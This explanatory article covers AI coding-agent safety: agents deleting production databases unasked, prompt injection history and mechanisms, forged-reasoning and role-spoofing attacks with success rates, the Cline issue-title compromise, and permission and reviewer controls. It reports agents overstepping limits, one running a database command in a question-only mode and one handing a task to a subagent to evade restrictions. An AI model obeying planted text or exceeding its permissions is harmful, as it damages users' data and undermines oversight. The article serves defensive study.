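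Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides agree on the command, on where the agent found the token, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. They disagree about whether Railway let users restrict a token's access. Crane wrote that it didn't, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had complete control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than it needed. On either account, the agent had far more authority than anyone had meant to give it.

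Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which protects against a careless person or a faulty script as much as against an agent.

Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, and PocketOS used a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping those customers reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

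Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. The reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the action. The agent's instructions are more informative. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules warned against destructive actions, and neither prevented the request.

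Abdelwahab argues that agents are more prone to this than people, because a person who runs a command knows why they are running it and that production and staging are different. That is often true, but Grigorev knew the difference and still allowed the wrong deletion. Crane proposes limiting tokens to particular operations, storing backups away from the original data, and requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself before destructive actions. These measures don't depend on the agent or its user understanding the system correctly.

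Similar reports go back at least to July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives, even though Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had declared a freeze on changes. A year later, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often agents make such mistakes, but they make it unsafe to assume that a newer model will correctly identify the database it is connected to.

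## How can text an agent reads take over what it does?

An attacker who writes text where an agent will read it can cause the same kind of damage that PocketOS and Grigorev's course platform suffered without being attacked.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarise the week's support messages. The agent can query the shop's database and send email. One message complains about a late parcel, then asks the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. The owner will probably never see that request, because the summary is meant to save them from reading the messages.

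### From a planted sentence to a tool call

Each time the model takes a turn, the harness assembles one long text containing the maker's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the owner's request, and the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it has written an answer or a tool call. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this text to work from.

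The harness labels each part of the model's input with a role that shows its source, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's request and "tool" for anything a tool returned. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) explains that modern systems begin and end each message with special tokens that ordinary content cannot contain. If a web page includes a typed copy of one, the software converts the copy into ordinary text. A model could therefore always identify the source of a sentence by looking back to the last genuine special token.

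Developers train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool result, but models learn this ranking from examples, and nothing forces them to follow it. A role marker, which labels where a piece of text came from, makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. When a model summarizes support messages, the marker can't remove all their influence on the output, because a useful summary has to depend on them.

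The stranger's sentence can therefore affect the model much as a request from the owner would. The model writes one tool call to read the customer table and another to send the email. The harness receives two well-formed calls to tools the owner has provided, and neither shows which sentence led to it. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

A harness can also give outside text too much authority before the model sees it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the harness rebuilds outside content at a higher instruction level. A model that followed its role markers perfectly would still obey the attacker, because the markers would assign the attacker's text that higher level.

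### How the problem got its name

Simon Willison named the problem on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which discussed examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence included an instruction to ignore the request and produce a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick it.

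Willison considered this a security flaw because developers were already building products by combining their own instructions with text from strangers. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post about remote work. People soon got it to post nonsense and a threat to overthrow the president.

The people attacking that bot were talking to it directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, which examined how an attacker could target somebody else's assistant. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They found that text on the page could steer the assistant even when the text was invisible to the user.

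Greshake and colleagues listed other ways to deliver such text, including emails, shared code, documents and images. Because the text could determine which tools a model called, they compared processing it to running arbitrary code. They also warned that an assistant that can read and send email could spread an attacker's instructions from one person to the next, and that an assistant with a memory could carry them into later sessions.

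Indirect prompt injection can harm a user who only made an ordinary request. Willison has complained that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. A developer who confuses the two may ignore prompt injection, thinking it can only embarrass the company that made the model.

### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A site that looks up users by name might build its query by joining fixed SQL text to whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can add a second command, such as one that deletes the table.

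Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the name and receives the name separately. Whatever the visitor types, the database can only treat it as a name to look up.

In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had separate inputs, but it still followed instructions placed in the data. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing language model designs.

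The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, an NCSC technical director, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that many security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because they assume the two work the same way. They may then expect a complete fix that doesn't exist.

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. His main reason is that a database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line telling it to approve theirs. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to ignore such lines, labelling the CV as data or scanning it for attacks, but he regards all of these as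 attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make.

He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

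David C also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because websites had come to depend on databases before most of them had protection. Companies are now adding language models to their products at a similarly early stage.

Parameterised queries also do little to protect an agent with a raw query tool. They stop hostile input from changing a fixed query, but a hijacked agent writes the whole query. They suit narrow tools such as the shop's order lookup, where the model supplies only the order number.

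### How models work out who is speaking

Models still confuse a stranger's text with a user's request, despite years of training with role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) proposed that this happens because models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, and they designed an attack to test this.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has its own role marker, and models learn to rely on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues used another model to write a short passage in the same style, arguing that a forbidden request was allowable. They put the passage in the user's message, where a model that tracked roles correctly would treat it as someone else's claim.

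One test of forged reasoning used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Without the forged reasoning, at most 4% of attacks succeeded on any model. With it, the success rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, so the models apparently were not evaluating the argument.

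The researchers then had the forged passages rewritten in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style of a model's reasoning. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Both figures are for chat requests with forged reasoning in the user's message. They are good evidence that style affects which text a model relies on, but they don't measure how often instructions hidden in web pages succeed.

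Ye and colleagues also measured the effect of each type of change. Rewriting only the sentence structure reduced the success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. They say these figures come from gpt-oss-20b alone, but elsewhere they report a starting rate above 80% for that model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

In a separate experiment, closer to an agent's normal work, an agent with a shell and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload the file. Across 100 pages, the plain instruction succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

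To see how models represent roles internally, the researchers put the same passages of web text under each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the text didn't vary between markers, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.

Across four openly available models, the classifier gave real user messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text even when they were labelled as tool output. Its scores also predicted which of 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent would work. About 2% succeeded in the group where the planted command scored lowest as user text, compared with 70% in the group where it scored highest.

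Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model, but Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Readable Before Actionable* that this is overstated. They gave two small models the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, and varied the quotation marks so that formatting would not reveal which was which. A classifier using the models' internal activity could usually tell the two apart, scoring about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

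Yu and colleagues then changed one model's internal activity along the direction that separated instructions from data. At the early and middle stages of the calculation, this never changed which of two tools the model chose. At later stages, it changed 82% to 98% of choices. A model may therefore register whether a command is an instruction well before this has much influence on its actions. The experiment tested only a simple choice between a weather tool and a calculator, so larger agents may behave differently.

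Edelman and colleagues explain why training can leave this weakness in place. In normal conversations, user messages have the right marker, the usual format and the style of a user, so a model that relies on style or superficial formatting will do almost as well in training as one that checks the marker. The difference appears only when an attacker writes text whose style or format doesn't match its marker.

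The researchers found that different models rely on different mixtures of cues. In their tests, attacks that imitated both the style and the format of a user message succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%), including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. The attacker could insert any text unfiltered, so these results show a weakness in the models but don't estimate the risk in a finished product.

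Ye and colleagues also trained a small experimental model to resist attacks that imitated style, and it became more vulnerable to attacks that imitated format. In a longer account of their work, they say that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including the models' own, and still don't track its source correctly.

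These findings suggest that David C's description of language models is too simple, since models carry some information about where text came from. His practical advice still holds, because nobody has shown that a model will reliably use that information when an attacker tries to mislead it.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, read content the attacker could have written, and send information out. The shop's agent can do all three, since it can read the customer table, read support messages and send email.

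Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. Without email or another route out, the agent could read the customer list but couldn't send it to the stranger. Such routes are easy to overlook. An agent can leak data by including it in the web address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user. Willison notes that when researchers reported such attacks, companies usually fixed them by closing the route.

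A single tool can provide all three abilities. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server could read public bug reports, access private projects and publish proposed code changes. A user can also combine the three abilities by connecting tools from different makers. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but no maker is responsible for checking the whole set.

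The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can read a planted instruction and has permission to delete the orders table could be made to delete it, even with no access to private data and no way to send anything out.

### How an issue title exposed Cline's releases

Cline, an open-source coding agent, shows how such permissions can combine. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a bot that ran Claude to sort issues (bug reports and requests) whenever someone opened one on the project's GitHub page. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what followed.

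A bot that sorts public issues has to read text from strangers, so some exposure was unavoidable. Cline's developers let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the bot, and their set-up inserted each issue's title directly into its prompt, among Cline's own instructions. Even a model that was good at distrusting tool results could have had trouble recognising that the title came from a stranger.

The developers also gave the bot a shell and tools for editing files and browsing the web, though a bot that labels and answers issues has little need for a shell. When Claude Code runs unattended, it normally denies most commands that nobody has approved in advance, but Cline had put the shell on the bot's list of allowed tools. Rizwan later wrote that this was equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access.

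Cline had limited some of the bot's permissions, so the bot could read the project's code but write only to issues. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a new test version of Cline each night. Someone who could run commands through the bot could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them.

That job held credentials meant for publishing test versions of Cline, but they could also publish the versions that ordinary users installed. Although the bot had no direct access to the credentials, an attacker could reach them through the cache.

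Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). He tested a planted title on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the unwanted command every time. The command installed a software package, which ran code that Claude had no chance to inspect. Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January and followed up several times. He received no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

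Cline then replaced its publishing credentials, but for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show this one. On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan anonymously claiming to have working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on. The next day, Cline told him it had revoked all the old ones.

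On 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads in the meantime. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and reports no theft of user data, but an attacker with the same access could have installed something much worse.

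The attacker probably got in through the bot, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything, and considered the bot the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's public test and used it against the bot. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

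Cline has since removed its AI sorting bots and says any replacement will be read-only, with no shell. Its release jobs no longer use the shared cache, and it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. These changes would limit the damage even if another model followed instructions planted in a title.

### Malicious code without a planted instruction

People who installed Cline 2.3.0 also got OpenClaw because the package contained a command to install it. The same thing would have happened if an agent had updated Cline for them. The agent would have done what its user asked without reading any instruction from the attacker, so even a model immune to prompt injection could install a compromised package like this one.

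Some attacks work only if a model mistakes outside text for a request. The attack on Cline's bot was one of these, because an ordinary program for sorting issues would have stored an issue's title without acting on it. Installing the altered package required no such mistake, and it affected people who typed the install command themselves.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research group. The researchers built a project with normal-looking installation steps and a package that deliberately failed on first use. The error message included instructions for the user to run a setup command. That command fetched harmful code from a source the attacker controlled and ran it, giving the attacker a shell on the developer's computer.

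0DIN calls this indirect prompt injection, and the agent is following text that the attacker wrote. But the user asked it to set up the project, and running a suggested command after an error is a normal part of that job. A person following the same steps could be fooled too. The harmful code also isn't in the project, so a careful reviewer or a scanner wouldn't find it there.

Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results would help little when the task requires following some of them. 0DIN recommends that agents show users what a command will run, including anything it fetches, and that developers treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code.

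## What does a default refusal stop, and what does it leave open?

A planted instruction does harm only if the agent reads it, the agent follows it, the surrounding system permits the resulting action, and that action does damage. All four were possible at Cline. Its bot read strangers' issue titles, Claude followed the planted instruction in Khan's tests, the bot's settings allowed shell commands, and an attacker could reach the publishing credentials through the shared cache.

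A default refusal withholds permission to run the command. If Cline had not allowed shell commands in advance, Claude Code would probably have denied this one, even though the title had fooled Claude. The refusal also doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the action. Anthropic wants its reviewer model to block a dangerous action whether it came from a planted instruction, a mistake or an agent doing more than its user asked.

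### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 meets a planted instruction, and the agent follows 2% of the instructions it meets. A million sessions then include 1,000 planted instructions and 20 hijacked actions. If the harness permits everything the agent proposes, all 20 go ahead. If it permits 5% of them, one does:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1

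To get the same result by training alone, the developer would have to cut the share of planted instructions the agent follows from 2% to 0.1%. The damage still depends on what the agent can reach. An email to the wrong person and a deleted production database each count as one action here.

### Why multiplying can give the wrong answer

The calculation works only if the 5% was measured on hijacked actions. A developer is more likely to have tested the reviewer on a general collection of attacks, including many that would never have fooled the agent.

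Suppose the developer shows a reviewer model all 1,000 planted instructions from the example, along with the action each one calls for, and the reviewer approves 50, or 5%. If it reads the same hostile text as the agent and has similar weaknesses, it will tend to approve the same attacks that fool the agent. If 10 of the 50 are among the 20 that fool the agent, 10 hijacked actions go ahead, instead of the 1 expected if the reviewer approved 5% of those 20.

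Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer for this reason. In its example, a file contains an instruction to post the project's `.env` file to a web address, and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer never sees that instruction, but it can see that the user didn't ask to send secrets to a stranger. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive case for the action. However, the reviewer then can't check where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel.

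Codex's reviewer can make that check because it normally sees relevant tool outputs, but a planted instruction may reach it through those outputs. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, "especially in adversarial or unusual contexts". Hiding the text from Anthropic's reviewer doesn't make it fully independent either, because a hijacked agent can still propose an action that looks like part of the user's task.

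A person who answers an approval prompt may also rely on the agent's account of the command. In Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command can include the agent's short description of what the command does. Anthropic removes these descriptions from the reviewer's input, but a person sees them next to the command.

The other rates in the example can change too, because attackers choose their targets and revise their text. A rate of 1 session in 1,000 might describe all the users of a product, but an attacker could trigger Cline's bot at any time by opening an issue. Suppose the attacker tried 100 differently worded titles, each with the example's invented 2% chance of hijacking the agent and 0.1% chance of also getting the action permitted. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87% without refusals and about 10% with them. Refusals help a great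 deal, but a 10% chance is still a serious risk for a project with many users.

Attackers have already adapted to better models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks that put direct instructions in a Wikipedia article. Later attacks copied the methods people use to deceive each other. Security researchers reported one to OpenAI in 2025. It was an email written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, and it stated that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details to an outside system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI says filters that scan incoming text usually miss attacks like this because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie.

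Refusals can make an attacker's repeated attempts easier to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user for input after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if it is scripted. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. These limits prevent endless attempts in one session, but an attacker can plant new text for the agent to read in the next session.

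### A database command in a mode meant for questions

The effect of a refusal also depends on what enforces it. An instruction such as "do not run commands that change anything" is part of the text the model reads, so other text can compete with it. The restructuring email did this by claiming that the assistant already had authorisation. Persuasive text doesn't weaken a check in the harness or the operating system.

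Cursor's Ask mode combined the two kinds of control. This mode of the coding tool is for questions, and users expect it to leave their files and systems alone. In *Agent Ran Database Command in Ask Mode*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user with a version built on 3 May 2026 described asking for "the command to run on postgres". Postgres is a common database program, which the user was running in a container on the same computer. The user wanted text to paste, but the agent ran the command itself, adding two columns to a table and filling in missing dates. The agent was using Kimi K2.5, a model from another company.

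No harm came of it. When the user objected, the agent listed the restrictions of Ask mode and wrote that it should have supplied the SQL without running it. Being able to produce the rule on request had not stopped the model from breaking it a few minutes earlier.

A member of Cursor's staff replied that the harness blocked file edits in Ask mode but restricted shell commands only through instructions to the model and, "when the platform supports it", a sandbox. The model may have read "give me the command to run" as a request to run it. The staff member called this a "known architecture limitation" and said the team was working on stricter enforcement. In the meantime, the user could require approval for commands containing certain words, such as the names of database programs. Adding "don't run it" to the request would make a mistake less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

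An ordinary request that could be read two ways got past the instruction, even though nobody was attacking this user. Someone who plants text for an agent to read can choose such wording deliberately.

A second thread, *Ask Mode Terminal Commands*, was about a version from late June. The user had forgotten that Ask mode was on and told the agent to undo a change with Git. The agent did so, then tried to commit the result and push it to the shared server. Staff explained that Ask mode removed the editing and MCP tools but left the shell available. If the sandbox was off, shell commands could run with full access.

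Cursor later turned off the shell in Ask mode on computers where the sandbox isn't available. This prevented the unwanted changes but also blocked harmless commands, such as the one that shows a project's history. The table lists the controls that Cursor's staff described in the two threads.

| Action in Ask mode | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Editing a file with the editing tool | The harness |
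| Using a tool on an MCP server | The harness |
| Changing something through the shell, with the sandbox on | The operating system |
| Changing something through the shell, with no sandbox, before the change | At most, instructions to the model |
| Changing something through the shell, with no sandbox available, after the change | The harness, which turns the shell off |
| Reading a file outside the project | Nothing, unless the user adds a rule |

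Where the sandbox was on, some users had the opposite complaint. In *Ask Mode ignores Auto-Run Allowlist approval for shell commands*, Nolte had set Cursor to ask before every shell command, yet Ask mode ran a Git status check without asking. Cursor skipped the approval because the sandbox made files read-only, so the command could not change them. The result was still a surprise because the setting was supposed to require a person's approval.

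Forum reports don't measure how often Cursor's Ask mode failed, since people rarely post about a mode that works. The staff replies are better evidence because they describe how Cursor had built the control. They also show that Ask mode could be a firm limit on one computer and only an instruction to the model on another.

### Enforced rules can have gaps

A rule enforced outside the model's instructions may still not cover every route to the same result. In *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a Cursor user described an agent that handed a database task to a subagent (a second agent that works on part of the job). The subagent had shell access, and the user had to stop it manually. Cursor's staff agreed that the restrictions should have applied to the subagent too.

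Anthropic's reviewer has a related problem. A subagent receives its task from the main agent where a user's message would normally go, so the task looks as if the user authorised it. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It checks the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still passes them on.

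Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, closed a similar gap in its coding agent. Its *Cortex Code changelog* records that a setting meant to restrict the agent to read-only SQL "is now enforced" in scripted runs and in read-only child sessions. Before that fix, a user who chose the setting could reasonably have believed it already applied in both cases.

Rules that block a program by matching the text of a command are also incomplete, because an agent can often call the same program another way. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and directs users who need such a boundary to the sandbox. Similarly, the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* warns that an agent can reach the same file through its file tools or a program started in the shell, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

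Some database tools now refuse certain commands themselves. Prisma's *AGENTS.md for databases* describes a check added to the company's command-line program in August 2025. If the program detects that a coding agent is using it to force a database reset, the command fails and tells the agent to stop and explain. This works even if the agent's harness would have allowed the command. But Prisma has to recognise the agent, and the check covers only Prisma's own reset command, so it doesn't stop a raw query that deletes the same tables.

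### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker who can't get a shell command approved may still be able to do harm in other ways. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, which lets the attacker influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Running shell commands is one possible sink, and following links and sending messages are others. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

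OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation, and that most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it has added a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in any web address the assistant is about to open. If the check finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Refusing to run shell commands would not prevent this kind of leak, because the assistant can leak the information just by opening a web page.

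By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without asking. One user, testing Ask mode with the sandbox on, found that the agent could read the shell's start-up file, where some people keep passwords and access keys. Cursor staff said this was intended, because the sandbox restricts changes and network use but not reading. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, users have been able to require approval for such reads since October 2026.

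Business tools can also cause harm within their limits. OpenAI describes a support agent, human or AI, who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps the amount. The cap reduces the damage, but a planted message could still get a refund below it, and no approval prompt would appear if the company had allowed refunds of that size.

Users of coding agents often make an exception for tests. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs the tests in many JavaScript projects, the user can choose not to be asked again, and Claude Code saves that rule for future sessions in the same repository. But `npm test`, like pytest, runs the project's own code, so an agent with permission to edit the project can change what the approved command does.

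In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad permissions, including those for package managers' run commands, but Anthropic admits that its list of them can't be complete. Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* suggests letting commands such as `npm install` and `make test` run without approval, although Cursor warns that the list of such commands is "best-effort, not a security boundary". Commands on that list skip Cursor's reviewer, which can open a script before deciding whether to run it.

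In Codex, test programs normally run inside the sandbox, but the user can add a rule that lets a command run outside it. OpenAI recommends such rules for specific exceptions and prefers a narrow rule for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, over a broad rule for every Python command. Even the narrow rule lets the project's test code run outside the sandbox, because `cargo test` starts that code.

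An agent can sometimes cause code to run just by editing a file, which the default allows. Many programmers use software that restarts a program whenever its code changes. Cursor warns that when automatic restarting is on, an agent's edits might run before the user can review them.

### When the user runs the command

An agent that refuses to run commands or queries can still give a misleading answer. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to list this week's unpaid invoices, and one supplier's message falsely claims that its bank details have changed. Just by reading the messages and summarizing them, the agent can include the new account number in an otherwise accurate list, and the owner may send money to that account.

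The assistant may also answer with a command that it would not run itself. If the user pastes that command into a terminal, it runs with all the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without a check by the reviewer model. Codex's default settings block network access, so a command that downloads and starts a program would fail at the download, but it would work in the user's own terminal. Refusing to run a harmful command can therefore leave the user worse off than letting a sandboxed agent try it.

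People do paste harmful commands. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) examines a technique in which attackers persuade people to start malicious software themselves. In one campaign, which involved no AI assistant, attackers used an email to lead people to a fake Portuguese tax authority site and tricked them into running a command that began the infection.

By December 2025, attackers were using people's trust in assistants for the same purpose. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, by the security company Huntress, describes shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations with instructions for installing data-stealing software. Huntress found several versions of the same conversations. According to IT Brew's *With shared AI chats malware masquerades as help* (2025), one of Huntress's customers had searched Google for technical help and followed a sponsored result to a conversation on ChatGPT's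 real website. The troubleshooting plan there included a command to paste into the terminal. Huntress's *The AI Attack Surface* describes a similar case in which a pasted command led to the theft of passwords, SSH keys and keys to cloud services.

The attackers had prepared those conversations in advance, so the cases don't show a planted instruction taking over the victim's own assistant. A test by the security company CloudSEK comes closer, because its researchers hid text in web pages to make AI summarisers present a command for the reader to run. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* reports that the hidden instructions consistently appeared in the summaries, often in place of the page's real content and sometimes mixed with it. The researchers used harmless commands and did not test whether readers would run them, but the Huntress cases make it likely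 that some would.

A user who receives a command this way may not know why the assistant didn't run it. An assistant that never runs shell commands would also refuse a harmless restart, so its refusal doesn't show whether the command is risky. Asking the same assistant whether the command is safe is a weak check, because the text that influenced the command is still in the conversation. The user can check what the command would change and whether it downloads anything, and can look it up in the software maker's documentation. For SQL that deletes or changes data, Cursor's staff suggest using a local copy of the database, or a transaction that the user can roll back before making the change permanent.

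## How often do planted instructions succeed against current agents?

The worked example in the last section assumed that an agent follows 2% of the planted instructions it meets. Measured rates for recent models range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### One set of attacks against two products

The most direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic paid to test both. Anthropic published the results in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs used the versions current on 17 July and ran 72 scenarios ten times each, without showing the scenarios to Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

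The company tested each product with its reviewer model on, and again in the mode that lets the agent act without permission checks.

| Agent | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks skipped | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
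| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

In Codex, the attacks succeeded about 137 times in 720 with full access and 42 times with Auto-review, so permissions made a large difference for a model that the attacks often worked on. The comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect, because full access also removes Codex's sandbox.

Claude's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to stop. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, a second run of that size would produce zero successes about one time in seven. The result is therefore weak evidence that auto mode would catch a hijacked agent, though it is good news about the Claude models.

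Most of the gap between the two products seems to come from the models. The attacks succeeded far less often against Claude running without permission checks than against GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer, even though Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting.

### How much a score of zero proves

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 720 attempts, that chance is about 5% when p is 0.4%, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% by the usual statistical standard.

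Each scenario ran ten times, and a model that recognises an attack once will tend to recognise it again, so the attempts were probably not independent. If the ten runs always agreed, the effective sample would be 72 scenarios, and the same calculation would allow a true rate as high as about 4%. The right figure probably lies between the earlier one and 4%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

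Those attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. They may therefore have suited Claude better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic may have since fixed the weaknesses they relied on, and nobody had tuned them against the newer models or auto mode. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on a different model. Attacks tuned on Sol would probably have had a success rate above 19%.

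Trajectory Labs also built its own browser connection for the test, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect a user from a software package whose ordinary-looking test instructions fetch a second, malicious package. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. However, Willison accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website.

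### What developers report in their system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release, have the most detail on prompt injection of any developer's. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios.

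The same card includes a harder test by the security company Gray Swan, in which an attacker gets up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but the same generation of models scored zero in the Trajectory Labs test.

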